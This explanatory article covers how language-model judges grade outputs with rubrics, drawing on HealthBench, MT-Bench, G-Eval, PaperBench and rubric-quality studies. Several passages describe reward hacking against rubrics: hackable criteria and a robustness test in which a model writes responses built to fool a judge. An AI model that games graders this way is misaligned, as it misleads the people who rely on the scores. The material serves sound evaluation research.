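A model judge is usually an ordinary language model prompted with an output and instructions for grading it. With a rubric, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion, and a program combines the verdicts into a score. Choices made in either step can change the score.

### One grading call

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source software for this kind of grading. Suppose it is grading a chatbot's reply to a patient who wants antibiotics for a cold. The judge receives the patient's question, the reply and one criterion, such as "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" (from the medical benchmark HealthBench). The standard prompt tells the judge to consider only this criterion, to be strict about facts and to be flexible about wording. A reply saying that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics only work on bacteria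 should therefore pass. The judge returns "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess" and explains why in a sentence or two, citing the reply.

Criteria that describe faults are easy to misread. Another HealthBench criterion is "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose" (warfarin is a blood thinner), and a reply that meets it contains dangerous advice. Autorubric prompts the judge to report only whether the fault is present, and the program subtracts the points afterwards. A reply that warns against doubling the dose does not meet the criterion.

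Some calls also include a reference answer, which can help even when the judge can solve the problem itself. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a test in which GPT-4 graded answers to ten mathematics questions, twice each. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials, sometimes on problems it solved correctly when asked separately. When told to work out the solution before grading, it failed in 6 trials, often because it copied the mistake in the answer it was grading. It failed in 3 when it solved the problem in a separate call and was then given that solution as the reference. A judge can supply its own reference only for problems it can solve, so harder problems need one from another source.

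A judge's explanation can influence its verdict only if the explanation comes first, because a language model writes its output from beginning to end. Autorubric's output format puts the verdict first, although developers can let the judge reason before it answers. Rao and Callison-Burch regard the explanations as after-the-fact rationalizations that help people audit the grading but don't replace human review.

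### Three formats

Rubric grading is one of three common formats, and each gives the judge a different question.

| Format | What the judge decides | What the result is |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Which of two answers is better, or whether they tie | A win rate against particular opponents |
| Direct scoring | How good one answer is, for example from 1 to 10 | A number on the judge's own scale |
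| Rubric grading | Whether one answer meets each criterion | A share of the available points |

A judge doesn't need an absolute standard for a good answer to make a pairwise comparison. But the result doesn't measure how good either answer is, so the better of two dangerous answers still wins. Comparing every pair of models also takes many more comparisons as models are added, from 45 per question for 10 models to 4,950 for 100. Because judges may favour whichever answer comes first, Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won twice.

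Direct scoring takes one call per answer, but the judge has to set its own standard for a score of 7. Zheng and colleagues expected these scores to shift more than pairwise results when developers replace the judge model, and to miss small differences between answers.

A rubric moves much of the decision from the judge to the rubric's author, who decides in advance how much a missing warning matters compared with a clumsy sentence. It also shows where an answer lost points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google shows above its search results. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. A direct score of 4 out of 10 would not have shown that they lost points mostly by leaving things out. However, the same percentage on two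 rubrics can mean different things, because one author may have listed only the essentials and the other everything that came to mind.

### MT-Bench and G-Eval

Zheng and colleagues created MT-Bench to test whether a model could replace people in judging chatbots. It consists of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories including writing, reasoning and coding. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. On the initial questions, excluding follow-ups, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

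These figures exclude ties, including cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. That left only 859 of 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a person. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. On the follow-up questions, the figures were 66% and 67%. GPT-4 therefore agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, with or without ties, but the 85% figure greatly overstates that agreement.

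Agreement also rose with the difference in quality between the two models, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A developer testing whether a new version is slightly better than the last one can therefore expect agreement of about 70%.

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, worked on direct scoring. Their prompt defines a quality such as coherence, and the model writes its own list of evaluation steps from the definition. It then follows these steps to score each text, usually from 1 to 5. The researchers noticed that models tended to give the same score, often a 3, to most texts, and almost always gave whole numbers even when the prompt requested decimals. They therefore weighted each possible score *s* by the probability *p*(*s*) that the model assigned to it:

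score = Σ *p*(*s*) × *s*

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses this method on a scale from 0 to 100. In its example, a judge assigns 60% probability to a score of 30 and 40% to a score of 40, so the weighted score is 34.

With GPT-4 as the judge, G-Eval's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings of the summaries in SummEval, compared with 0.192 for ROUGE-1. (A rank correlation is 1 if two sets of scores put the texts in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.) The correlation was 0.500 without the evaluation steps and 0.502 without the probability weighting. Most of the improvement over ROUGE-1's word counting therefore came from having a capable model read the text, and little came from these two refinements.

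G-Eval used the same definition of coherence for every summary, and MT-Bench's instructions were similarly general. But a general definition of good medical advice doesn't specify what a patient who has missed a dose of warfarin should be told, so researchers began writing a separate rubric for each task.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. A group of 262 physicians wrote the criteria and gave each one between −10 and +10 points. In the 3,474 rubrics that Agnoli and colleagues used, about 30% of the criteria describe something the answer should avoid. GPT-4.1, the official grader, marks each criterion as met or not met.

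OpenAI checked GPT-4.1 against physicians using 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the check covers 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, a response and a criterion. Two physicians usually judged each case, giving 60,896 judgements in total.

The measure of agreement was *macro-F1*. For the verdict "met", the F1 score is the harmonic mean of two shares, the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that the physician agrees with and the share of the physician's "met" verdicts that the grader also gives. It is low if either share is low. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent one for "not met". *ClinConsensus* (2026) points out that macro-F1, like balanced accuracy, is less sensitive than raw agreement to an imbalance between the two verdicts. A grader that always gave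 "met" would score about 0.44 here.

GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on a random sample of 3,000 examples and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for physicians compared with one another. GPT-4.1 agrees with a physician about as well as a second physician would.

But the check leaves out the tens of thousands of criteria written for single conversations. *MeditronFO* (2026) suggests that this omission matters. It used a different grader, Gemma-4-31B, which did about as well on the same check, scoring 0.698 against 0.672 for the physicians. Gemma's score for the model gpt-oss-120b was 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's published score on the full benchmark, but 6.4 points lower on a version limited to the general criteria. Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the specific criteria and stricter on the general ones. A third grader, Qwen3-30B-A3B, put the full score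 16.3 points above OpenAI's. Some of these gaps may come from differences in how the two teams ran gpt-oss-120b, but that would not explain the 9.4-point gap between the two replacement graders. HealthBench scores from different graders are therefore not comparable, even if the graders agree with physicians equally well on the general criteria. A grader may also overrate models from its own family.

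### PaperBench

HealthBench's rubrics are lists, but larger tasks need more structure. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) had AI agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, without seeing the original code. Each paper has a rubric in the form of a tree. The top node is the requirement that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions. The next level lists those contributions, and further levels break them down until an expert could check each requirement in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have a total of 8,316 of these smallest requirements, called leaves. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's original authors.

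The judge passes or fails each leaf, and the score of every node above is the weighted average of the nodes directly below it. If a paper has two equally weighted contributions and one of them splits into four equally weighted requirements, each requirement is worth an eighth of the paper's score. The trees range from 94 to 2,551 nodes, and each paper counts equally in the final average, so one requirement in a small tree can affect that average far more than one in a large tree.

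There are three kinds of leaf, and the judge sees different files for each:

- *Code development*: the submitted code seems to implement a certain part of the paper correctly.
- *Execution*: a certain step actually happened when the benchmark's staff ran the code on a clean machine.
- *Result match*: the output supports a certain finding from the paper. For these leaves the judge sees the logs and output files but not the source code.

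Grading only the first kind of leaf cuts the cost of the judge from $66 to $10 per submission and removes the need to run the code. But for OpenAI's model o1, scores on this cheaper version had a correlation of only 0.48 with scores on the full benchmark. This fits with the evidence from coding benchmarks that reading code and running it catch different faults.

Starace and colleagues also tested the judge against their own hand grading of attempts at five papers. They had adapted some of these attempts from the original authors' code. As the judge, o3-mini achieved an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. The larger o1 reached 0.84 but cost $830 per paper, while GPT-4o cost $120 and reached 0.73. Human grading took tens of hours per paper, so o3-mini was a reasonable choice even though it got about one leaf in six wrong. These errors matter most if they are systematic, since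 a judge that accepts plausible code too readily will raise the whole score.

### Turning verdicts into a score

Even if every verdict is correct, the score depends on how the program combines them. Take a rubric for answering a parent who asks how to treat a child's fever:

- +5: gives a correct dose of paracetamol
- +3: lists warning signs that need a doctor
- +2: asks how old the child is
- −4: recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children

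One response gives the correct dose and asks the child's age, but also suggests aspirin. It earns 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 points. HealthBench divides the points earned by the sum of the positive points, which is 10 here:

score = 3 / 10 = 0.30

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that also gives credit for each fault the response avoids, and divide by the sum of all the weights without their signs. The response met criteria worth 7 points and avoided no faults, so its score is

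score = (5 + 2 + 0) / (5 + 3 + 2 + 4) = 7 / 14 = 0.50

An empty answer recommends no aspirin and gets 4/14, or 0.29, for saying nothing.

| Response | Points earned | Divided by positive points | With credit for avoided faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose, asks age, no aspirin | 7 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Correct dose, asks age, suggests aspirin | 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Only suggests aspirin | −4 | −0.40 | 0 |

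For this rubric the second score is always the points earned plus 4, divided by 14. So the two formulas rank responses to the same question in the same order. They can still rank models differently over several questions. Suppose there is a second question whose rubric has only two criteria, worth +7 and +3. Model A earns 7 points on the fever question and 3 on the second one, while model B earns 2 and 7. Dividing by positive points puts A ahead, by 0.50 to 0.45. Giving credit for avoided faults puts B ahead, by 0.56 to 0.54, because the penalty in the fever rubric makes each point there worth only a fourteenth of the score. (All the weights in Mahmoud and colleagues' own datasets were positive, and in that case the formulas are identical.)

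Procedures also differ in how they treat negative scores. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that the official HealthBench procedure lets a single conversation score below zero and limits only the final average to between 0 and 1. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) and Autorubric instead raise each negative score to zero before averaging. If a model scores −0.40 on one conversation and 0.60 on another, its average is 0.10 under the official procedure and 0.30 when negative scores are raised to zero. Raising them also gives the response that only suggests aspirin the same score as an empty one, which seems wrong for medical advice.

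Some benchmarks give no partial credit. PhysicianBench, a benchmark used in *InclusionMed* (2026), counts a case as passed only if the model passes every checkpoint. This rule suits work where one failure spoils the result, but it makes long rubrics hard to pass. A model that meets each of ten criteria 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 35% of cases.

The same response to the parent can therefore score 0.30, score 0.50 or fail, even when everyone agrees on what it contains. Someone checking whether the advice is safe to show to parents probably needs the aspirin verdict on its own.

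### Setting up the judge

By default, Autorubric grades each criterion in a separate call, because a judge that sees them all together may let a good impression on one criterion affect its verdicts on the others. With three judges and twelve criteria, this takes 36 calls per response. Grading all the criteria in one call per judge takes only three, but it can change the verdicts.

Criteria can also have more than two possible verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash as a judge on CHARM-100, a set of 100 chatbot conversations that a language model had written and labelled. The judge matched the label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion. On four graded criteria, such as helpfulness, it matched exactly only 38–58% of the time but was within one step 85–93% of the time. Only one criterion was yes-or-no, and it may have been easier to judge, so the result doesn't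 show that yes-or-no criteria are better in general. A graded scale can also preserve differences that a yes-or-no verdict would lose.

If the judge may answer "cannot assess", the program needs a rule for the missing verdict. Suppose the fever response lists its warning signs in an attachment that the judge can't open. Autorubric normally skips such a criterion, which removes its 3 points from the denominator and raises the score from 3/10 to 3/7 (0.43). Half credit would make it 0.45. Rao and Callison-Burch tell the judge to abstain rarely, which seems sensible given how much the rule can change the score.

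Showing the judge a few graded examples helps somewhat. On 819 verdicts about students' chemistry answers, five examples per criterion raised accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 wrong verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. An older, much smaller model that other researchers trained specifically for this task reached 86.8%.

The choice of judge model made a much larger difference. On 80 of the CHARM-100 conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched 60.4% of the labels exactly, GPT-5.4-nano 51.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 19.4%. Running the same judge several times and combining the verdicts raised Gemini's figure by at most 1.1 points and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's by 2.0 to 4.1. A majority vote of all three models matched 57.1%, less than Gemini alone, presumably because the two weaker judges could outvote it. The researchers ran each setup only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

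Another option is to make the judge cite evidence. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, do this in a system called RULERS, which works in three stages:

1. A model turns the rubric into a detailed checklist once, and the system then locks it, so that every text faces the same checklist.
2. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites passages from the text. Where possible, a program checks that the citations are genuine.
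3. A statistical model, fitted to 200 texts that people have scored, converts the results to the human scale.

The program can confirm that a cited passage exists but not that it supports the judge's verdict. Citations also help less when the fault in a response is an omission, since there is no passage to cite.

The RULERS paper measures agreement with human scores using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. On a set of student essays, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, RULERS reached 0.71, and the simple method of just asking for a score reached 0.46. But RULERS had learned from 200 human scores and the simple method had not. Giving the simple method the same statistical adjustment raised it to 0.54, so the adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap. On a set of summaries, RULERS reached 0.40 and the adjusted simple method 0.37, but the simple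 method was ahead with only 100 human-scored examples.

Removing the requirement to cite evidence lowered agreement on all four datasets, by 0.02 to 0.05. The standard errors were mostly about as large as these drops, so this is only weak evidence that citations make the scores more accurate. Citations may still be worth having because they let a person check a disputed verdict quickly. Removing the step that matches the judge's scores to the distribution of human scores lowered agreement more, by 0.04 to 0.11.

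Using several judges can be useful even if their combined verdict is no better than a single judge's, because it shows which results depend on the judge. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade reports from three AI research tools against 931 criteria. The judges agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave OpenAI's tool 0.62 and Gemini 3 Flash gave it 0.77, but both ranked Google's tool first, OpenAI's second and xAI's third. The benchmark's original judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had put OpenAI's tool slightly ahead of Google's, by 0.703 to 0.693. All three judges put xAI's tool last, so that result is much more reliable than the order of the top two.

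## What makes a rubric valid

A wrong score can come from a judge error, which is a wrong verdict on a criterion, or from a rubric error, which is a fault in the criteria or their weights. Even a perfect judge doesn't remove a rubric error. For example, if a traveller asks where to eat in Lisbon and the rubric gives most of its points for listing museums, a judge that makes no mistakes will give a list of museums a high score.

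Using more judges, repeating runs, or comparing the judge with people who apply the same rubric won't show that a rubric has the wrong criteria. For example, OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grading with physicians' grading, but this did not test whether HealthBench had the right criteria.

### Nine ways a rubric can fail

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubric errors into nine types. The researchers, most of them at the data company Snorkel AI, had experts criticise 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. A language model grouped the first criticisms into candidate types, and the experts revised the list over four rounds, until further rubrics produced no new types.

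The examples below are invented, and all concern the task of writing a notice to tell a building's tenants that the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 12.

| Type | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The notice is clear and professional" | Graders have different ideas of what is professional |
| Ungrounded verification | "The plumber's phone number is correct" | Nobody has given the grader the number |
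| Non-atomic | "Gives the day, the hours and the reason" | A notice without the reason has no agreed verdict |
| Missing criteria | No criterion covers the hours | A notice that leaves them out loses nothing |
| Rigid | "Opens with the words 'Dear residents'" | "Dear tenants" fails |
| Redundant | "States the day" and "Tells tenants which day is affected" | One mistake costs points twice |
| Hackable | "Contains at least eight tips" | Eight useless tips pass |
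| Misaligned | "Persuades tenants to use less water" | The landlord never asked for this |
| Miscalibrated weighting | 5 points for a letterhead, 1 for the hours | A useless notice on nice paper does well |

Subjective, ungrounded and non-atomic criteria mainly harm reliability, because two careful graders can reach different verdicts. They also make it harder to tell whether an error comes from the judge or the rubric. A better judge might look up the plumber's number, but no judge can grade "professional" correctly until somebody defines it for the task. The other six types harm validity, even though graders may agree perfectly when applying them.

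Aich and colleagues also give rules for borderline cases. Two related criteria are not redundant if a response can meet one without the other, as with code that compiles but fails its tests. A strict criterion is not rigid if the task is strict, so requiring "Dear residents" would be fine if the landlord had asked for those words. Hackability depends on whether a poor response could easily get full marks.

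*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) applies a version of this taxonomy to medical benchmarks and adds another type, *low signal*, for rubrics that give almost the same score to responses of clearly different quality. This flaw is hard to notice from the rubric alone. A rubric that only required the notice to mention water and fit on one page would look harmless, but nearly every current model would get full marks.

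### Essential criteria and their weights

Some faults are measurable before anyone grades a response. One measure, which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe published in 1975, is the *content validity ratio*. A panel of *N* experts votes on whether each criterion is essential to the task, and if *n* of them say yes, the ratio is

CVR = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

If four of five experts call a criterion essential, its ratio is (4 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.6. The ratio is 1 when all the experts do, 0 when exactly half do, and −1 when none do. Aich and colleagues call a criterion *core* if its ratio is above zero, which takes at least three votes from a panel of five. The experts vote only on the criteria they are given, so a rubric with a high average ratio may still be missing criteria.

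A rubric can consist entirely of sensible criteria and still give them the wrong weights. *Failure score retention* measures how much of the score a response can keep after failing one core criterion and satisfying all the others. It takes the worst case, which is the core criterion with the smallest weight:

retention = 1 − (smallest core weight) / (sum of all weights, ignoring signs)

The rubric for the parent of a feverish child had weights of +5, +3, +2 and −4. Suppose the panel considers asking the child's age a core criterion because the dose depends on it. The criterion is worth 2 points, so a response that fails only this one keeps 1 − 2/14, or 86%, of the score. (This counts 4 points of credit for avoiding aspirin; dividing by the positive points, as HealthBench does, gives 80%.) If the panel raises the weight from 2 to 6 and the correct dose, worth 5, is also core, the dose now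 has the smallest core weight. The most a response can then keep after failing a core criterion is 1 − 5/18, or 72%.

Retention is hard to compare between short and long rubrics. With 20 equally weighted core criteria, it is always 95%, because each criterion is worth a twentieth of the score. Average retention was also 95% across the 60 expert-written rubrics that Aich and colleagues examined, so that figure alone doesn't show that the experts chose bad weights.

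The stronger evidence of bad weights comes from comparing the order of the criteria. Aich and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each rubric's weights and its content validity ratios. It should be positive if the author gave more points to what the panel considered more essential. The average was only 0.195, and in 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed the calculation it was negative, so these rubrics tended to give more points to less essential criteria. (In the other 12, every criterion had the same ratio, which leaves nothing to rank.)

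The paper's abstract attributes the judgements of importance to "an expert panel", but the panel was simulated. GPT-5.5 read each task and invented five experts, such as a cardiologist and a documentation auditor for a review of ambulance records, and a model then voted as each of them. Real experts wrote the rubrics, so when a rubric and the simulated panel disagree about what matters, the rubric's author may well be right. Five roles played by one model are also less independent than five people, and a correlation slightly below zero could become positive if one or two votes changed. The 10 rubrics are therefore good candidates for human review, but it is too early to call them wrong.

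### Detecting faults by measurement

Aich and colleagues then tested whether measurements of this kind can identify what is wrong with a rubric. They put known defects into copies of the same 60 rubrics, half from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and half from Terminal-Bench. For every defect type except miscalibrated weighting, they damaged half of the criteria in each rubric, which gave 480 copies. For 15 of the rubrics, they also made versions with a quarter and three quarters of the criteria damaged, which added 240 copies for a total of 720.

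GPT-5.5 helped score every copy on 17 measures, including the average content validity ratio, the number of criteria and the amount of duplication. A simple statistical classifier then predicted the defect from the changes in these measures. It was right on 75.0% of the 480 half-damaged copies, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Most of its mistakes were between similar types of defect. Accuracy rose to 89.4% when subjective and ungrounded criteria were treated as one type, and misaligned and rigid criteria as another.

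Claude Opus 4.8 read only the rubric and the task before naming the defect, and it was correct 56.7% of the time, 18 points below the classifier. But the comparison favours the classifier, which had learned from labelled examples and saw how each damaged rubric differed from the undamaged original. Someone checking a new rubric has no such original. Opus also had to recognise the 60 undamaged rubrics, which the classifier did not, and it called only 18% of them sound. Without those rubrics, Opus named about 61% of the defects correctly, which narrows the gap to about 14 points.

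The model missed all 60 rubrics with ungrounded criteria, and it labeled about three times as many rubrics misaligned as actually were. A developer who asks a model to review a rubric should therefore expect many false alarms about misalignment, and should check separately that the grader has the facts it needs.

The measures can also be misleading. When the researchers merged pairs of criteria, which makes a rubric harder to apply, average relevance went up because merged criteria touch on more of the task and so seem more relevant. Maximising average relevance will therefore produce rubrics with a few very broad criteria.

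When only the weights changed, 16 of the 17 measures stayed almost the same because they depend on the rubric's wording. Weights therefore need separate checks, such as failure score retention.

### Whether judges follow the criteria

A good rubric also has little effect if the judge reaches its verdict some other way. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from users of a chatbot comparison site. Four judge models compared pairs of responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers fitted a formula that predicts the overall verdict from the five scores:

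overall = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × correctness + *b*₂ × completeness + … + error

If the judge had based its verdict on the criteria with fixed weights, the error would be close to zero. The share of the variation that the formula could not explain was large for every judge:

| Judge | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | – | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 45% |
| QwQ-32B | 52% | 60–61% |
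| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 71% | 87–91% |

Letting the criteria interact, so that style could matter more in a correct answer, explained only 2 to 4 points more.

Some of the unexplained part may not be a fault. The instructions told the judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the type of question. A judge that gave more weight to correctness in mathematics and to style in poetry would be following them, but a formula with one set of weights for all questions would count some of this as error. That seems unlikely to account for 87–91%. All four judges are well behind current models, and the study covers only one benchmark, so the figures are weak evidence of how a strong judge would do today.

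Most pairs of the five criteria also had a rank correlation above 0.93, so a score for style carried almost the same information as a score for correctness. The judge may be basing all five scores on one general impression. The correlations could also arise because good responses are good in most respects, but a response's correctness and conciseness should differ fairly often. Asking about each criterion separately changed the scores considerably but kept the models in the same order.

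Arena-Hard Auto produces its published ranking by converting the judge's verdicts into Elo ratings, a method from chess that estimates each player's strength from wins and losses. After the conversion, the rubric's five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in the ratings. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides the uncertainty in the original verdicts. Some of the improvement is legitimate because averaging reduces random error, but the ranking may still reflect the judge's general impression instead of the five criteria.

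Benchmarks such as HealthBench avoid part of the problem because a program combines the verdicts, so the judge can't ignore the weights.

### Criteria change as people read outputs

Writing the whole rubric before looking at any outputs prevents the author from tailoring it to a favourite model, but it is difficult. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine software practitioners build automatic checks for a language model that extracted well-known people and organisations from tweets. Participants graded the model's outputs with a thumbs up or down, and a tool called EvalGen suggested criteria and looked for checks that matched their grades.

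Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they had not expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. The researchers call this *criteria drift*. For instance, two participants started with a rule that every extracted item must be a proper noun. After seeing that many outputs mixed proper nouns with other words, they wanted to require only that most items were proper nouns. Another participant had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only the hashtag "#Nike", a question that did not come up until some outputs dropped the hash sign.

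Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to grade some before they could work out what those criteria were. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they thought was fine, just to stay consistent with earlier grades. This makes the grades look more reliable, but they reflect what the person wants less accurately.

Each participant had at most 40 minutes, but Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the model's outputs, and a new model would produce different outputs. They compare this to courts, which keep refining legal standards as new cases arrive. The study can't show how common the problem is, because it had only nine participants, working mostly on one small task, but teachers also revise their marking schemes as they read students' work.

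Adding a criterion for an unexpected fault makes the rubric more complete, but relaxing a requirement from "all" to "most" because the model often fails it may just lower the standard to what the model can do. Either change makes old and new scores incomparable, so the developer has to grade the old outputs again. A sensible compromise is to revise the rubric on a trial set of outputs from several models, then freeze it before grading the outputs for the actual evaluation.

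### Rubrics written by models

Expert rubrics take so long to write that developers increasingly have language models write them. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) had five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, write criteria for four collections of text that people had already rated, and checked how many matched one on the human list of criteria. When the models had seen no examples, an average of 91% of their criteria matched for conversation, 87% for replies to instructions, 73% for summaries of biomedical papers and 61% for summaries of news.

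These percentages measure only whether the models' criteria appear on the human list. A model that wrote a single criterion, "fluent", could score 100% and miss everything else on the list. A good criterion that people had not thought of lowers the model's score.

Even with good criteria, the models did not always grade well. When they applied the human-written rubrics, their scores had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.77 to 0.82 for conversation, but only −0.09 to 0.30 for biomedical summaries. People wrote the criteria for both tasks, so model-written rubrics can't explain the difference. More likely, the models could not judge the quality of biomedical summaries.

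The same pattern appeared when models shared rubrics. Siro and colleagues had all five models apply criteria written by Llama. Agreement between the models, where 1 is perfect, was 0.73 to 0.81 for conversation and below 0.2 for biomedical summaries. With GPT-4o's criteria, agreement was somewhat lower for conversation, at 0.40 to 0.78, and no higher for biomedical summaries.

Keeping the judge the same and changing only the rubric isolates the rubric's effect more clearly. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) does this on two benchmarks where the judge picks the better of two responses. JudgeBench contains difficult questions in areas such as mathematics and coding, and PPE records which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The judges wrote their own rubrics, and the table gives the percentage of pairs they got right.

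| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the task alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written after seeing sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Recursive method | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Both judges did much worse with a rubric written from the task alone than with no rubric, and on JudgeBench they did worse than chance. Ties may explain some of this, because two responses that meet the same general criteria get the same score, which leaves no winner. The judges did much better when the rubric was written with sample responses in view, much as reading outputs helped the practitioners in the EvalGen study. But even these rubrics beat having no rubric in only one of the four cases.

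The recursive method tries to fix the rubric in several steps:

1. A model writes criteria after reading the task and eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. "Explains the cause" might become "names the faulty valve" and "explains why the valve failed".
3. The system removes criteria that overlap with others, and criteria on which a weak model's responses beat a strong model's.
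4. These steps repeat until the system has rejected 15 proposed criteria.
5. Finally, it sets the weights so that closely related criteria don't dominate the score.

The average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. Shen and colleagues explain the removal of overlap with a formula for how likely the combined criteria are to pick the wrong response. In the simplest case, *m* equally weighted criteria each favour the better response by an average of *μ*, with random error of variance *σ*² and a correlation *r* between the errors of any two. The chance of a wrong choice shrinks as this quantity grows:

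*m μ*² / (*σ*² (1 + (*m* − 1) *r*))

If the criteria's errors are independent (*r* = 0), 20 criteria are worth 20 times as much as one. If the errors are correlated at *r* = 0.5, 20 criteria are worth only 1.9 times as much as one, which is less than two independent criteria are worth.

In the experiments, most of the improvement came from the criteria, not the weights. With GPT-4o on JudgeBench, the method reached 70.0% when every criterion counted equally and 73.3% with the adjusted weights. The sample responses mattered much more. Accuracy fell to 62.3% with samples only from GPT-4o, but was 72.4% with samples only from Gemini. Gemini was probably the better problem solver, so its samples may have helped partly by letting GPT-4o write criteria that contained the right answer. If so, the method would help less on tasks that none of the sample responses gets right. Removing criteria that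 favour the weaker model is also risky, because that model may be better at something, such as keeping an answer short.

Shen and colleagues did not include human-written rubrics, so their results don't show whether models write better rubrics than experts do. The EvalGen study suggests that combining human and model input works well. On 100 product descriptions, a fully automatic system wrote nine checks and caught 49% of the bad descriptions. When a person chose the criteria first, EvalGen caught 73% with four checks. On medical transcripts, both systems caught 33% of the bad outputs, but EvalGen used three checks and the automatic system used five. But in the product test, both wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions, so neither set of checks was ready to use without review.

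### Auditing and repairing a rubric

A rubric that developers reuse for thousands of tasks deserves a more thorough check than one written for a single question. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, built a system at Amazon for this purpose. It can derive a general rubric from pairs of responses where people preferred one, and it audits any rubric in four respects:

- *Structure*: whether each criterion covers one behaviour and is specific enough to apply.
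- *Reliability*: whether different judges, repeated runs and reworded criteria give similar results.
- *Preference fit*: whether the rubric helps a judge predict which response people preferred.
- *Robustness*: how easily a response can score well while violating the intent of a criterion.

In the robustness test, one model writes responses designed to exploit a criterion, and a judge scores them from 0 to 10. If a response scores at least 7, another model that doesn't see the score decides whether it is a real exploit. The *verified fool rate* is the share of attempts that succeed.

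Roy and colleagues compared rubrics from six methods, including their own, and none was best in every respect. Reliability was a poor guide to robustness. Judges using Inverse CAI's rubrics agreed fairly well (0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but 52% of attacks on those rubrics succeeded. Agreement was much lower with Auto-Rubric's rubrics, at 0.32, yet only 30% of attacks succeeded. However, Auto-Rubric's criteria were so narrow that a typical one applied to just 3% of prompts in the one dataset where the researchers measured this.

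PReMISE repairs two rubric faults separately. If a rubric predicts preferences badly, the system drops criteria that distinguish responses without favouring the one people chose. Length is a typical example, because responses often differ in length but people don't consistently prefer the longer one. Dropping such criteria raised the judges' average accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%, which brought PReMISE's rubric level with the other methods, at 67.5% to 68.7%. The smallest of the three judges, Qwen3-32B, still did better with no rubric.

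If a rubric is easy to exploit, a model rewrites the criteria using responses that wrongly passed or failed. It can limit when a criterion applies, split it, list things that earn no credit, or cap the score when something essential is missing. In the water notice, "Gives tenants useful advice" might become "Gives advice on managing without water for three hours; general tips on saving water earn no credit". The system keeps a new version only if it lowers the fool rate without reducing agreement between judges by more than a set amount.

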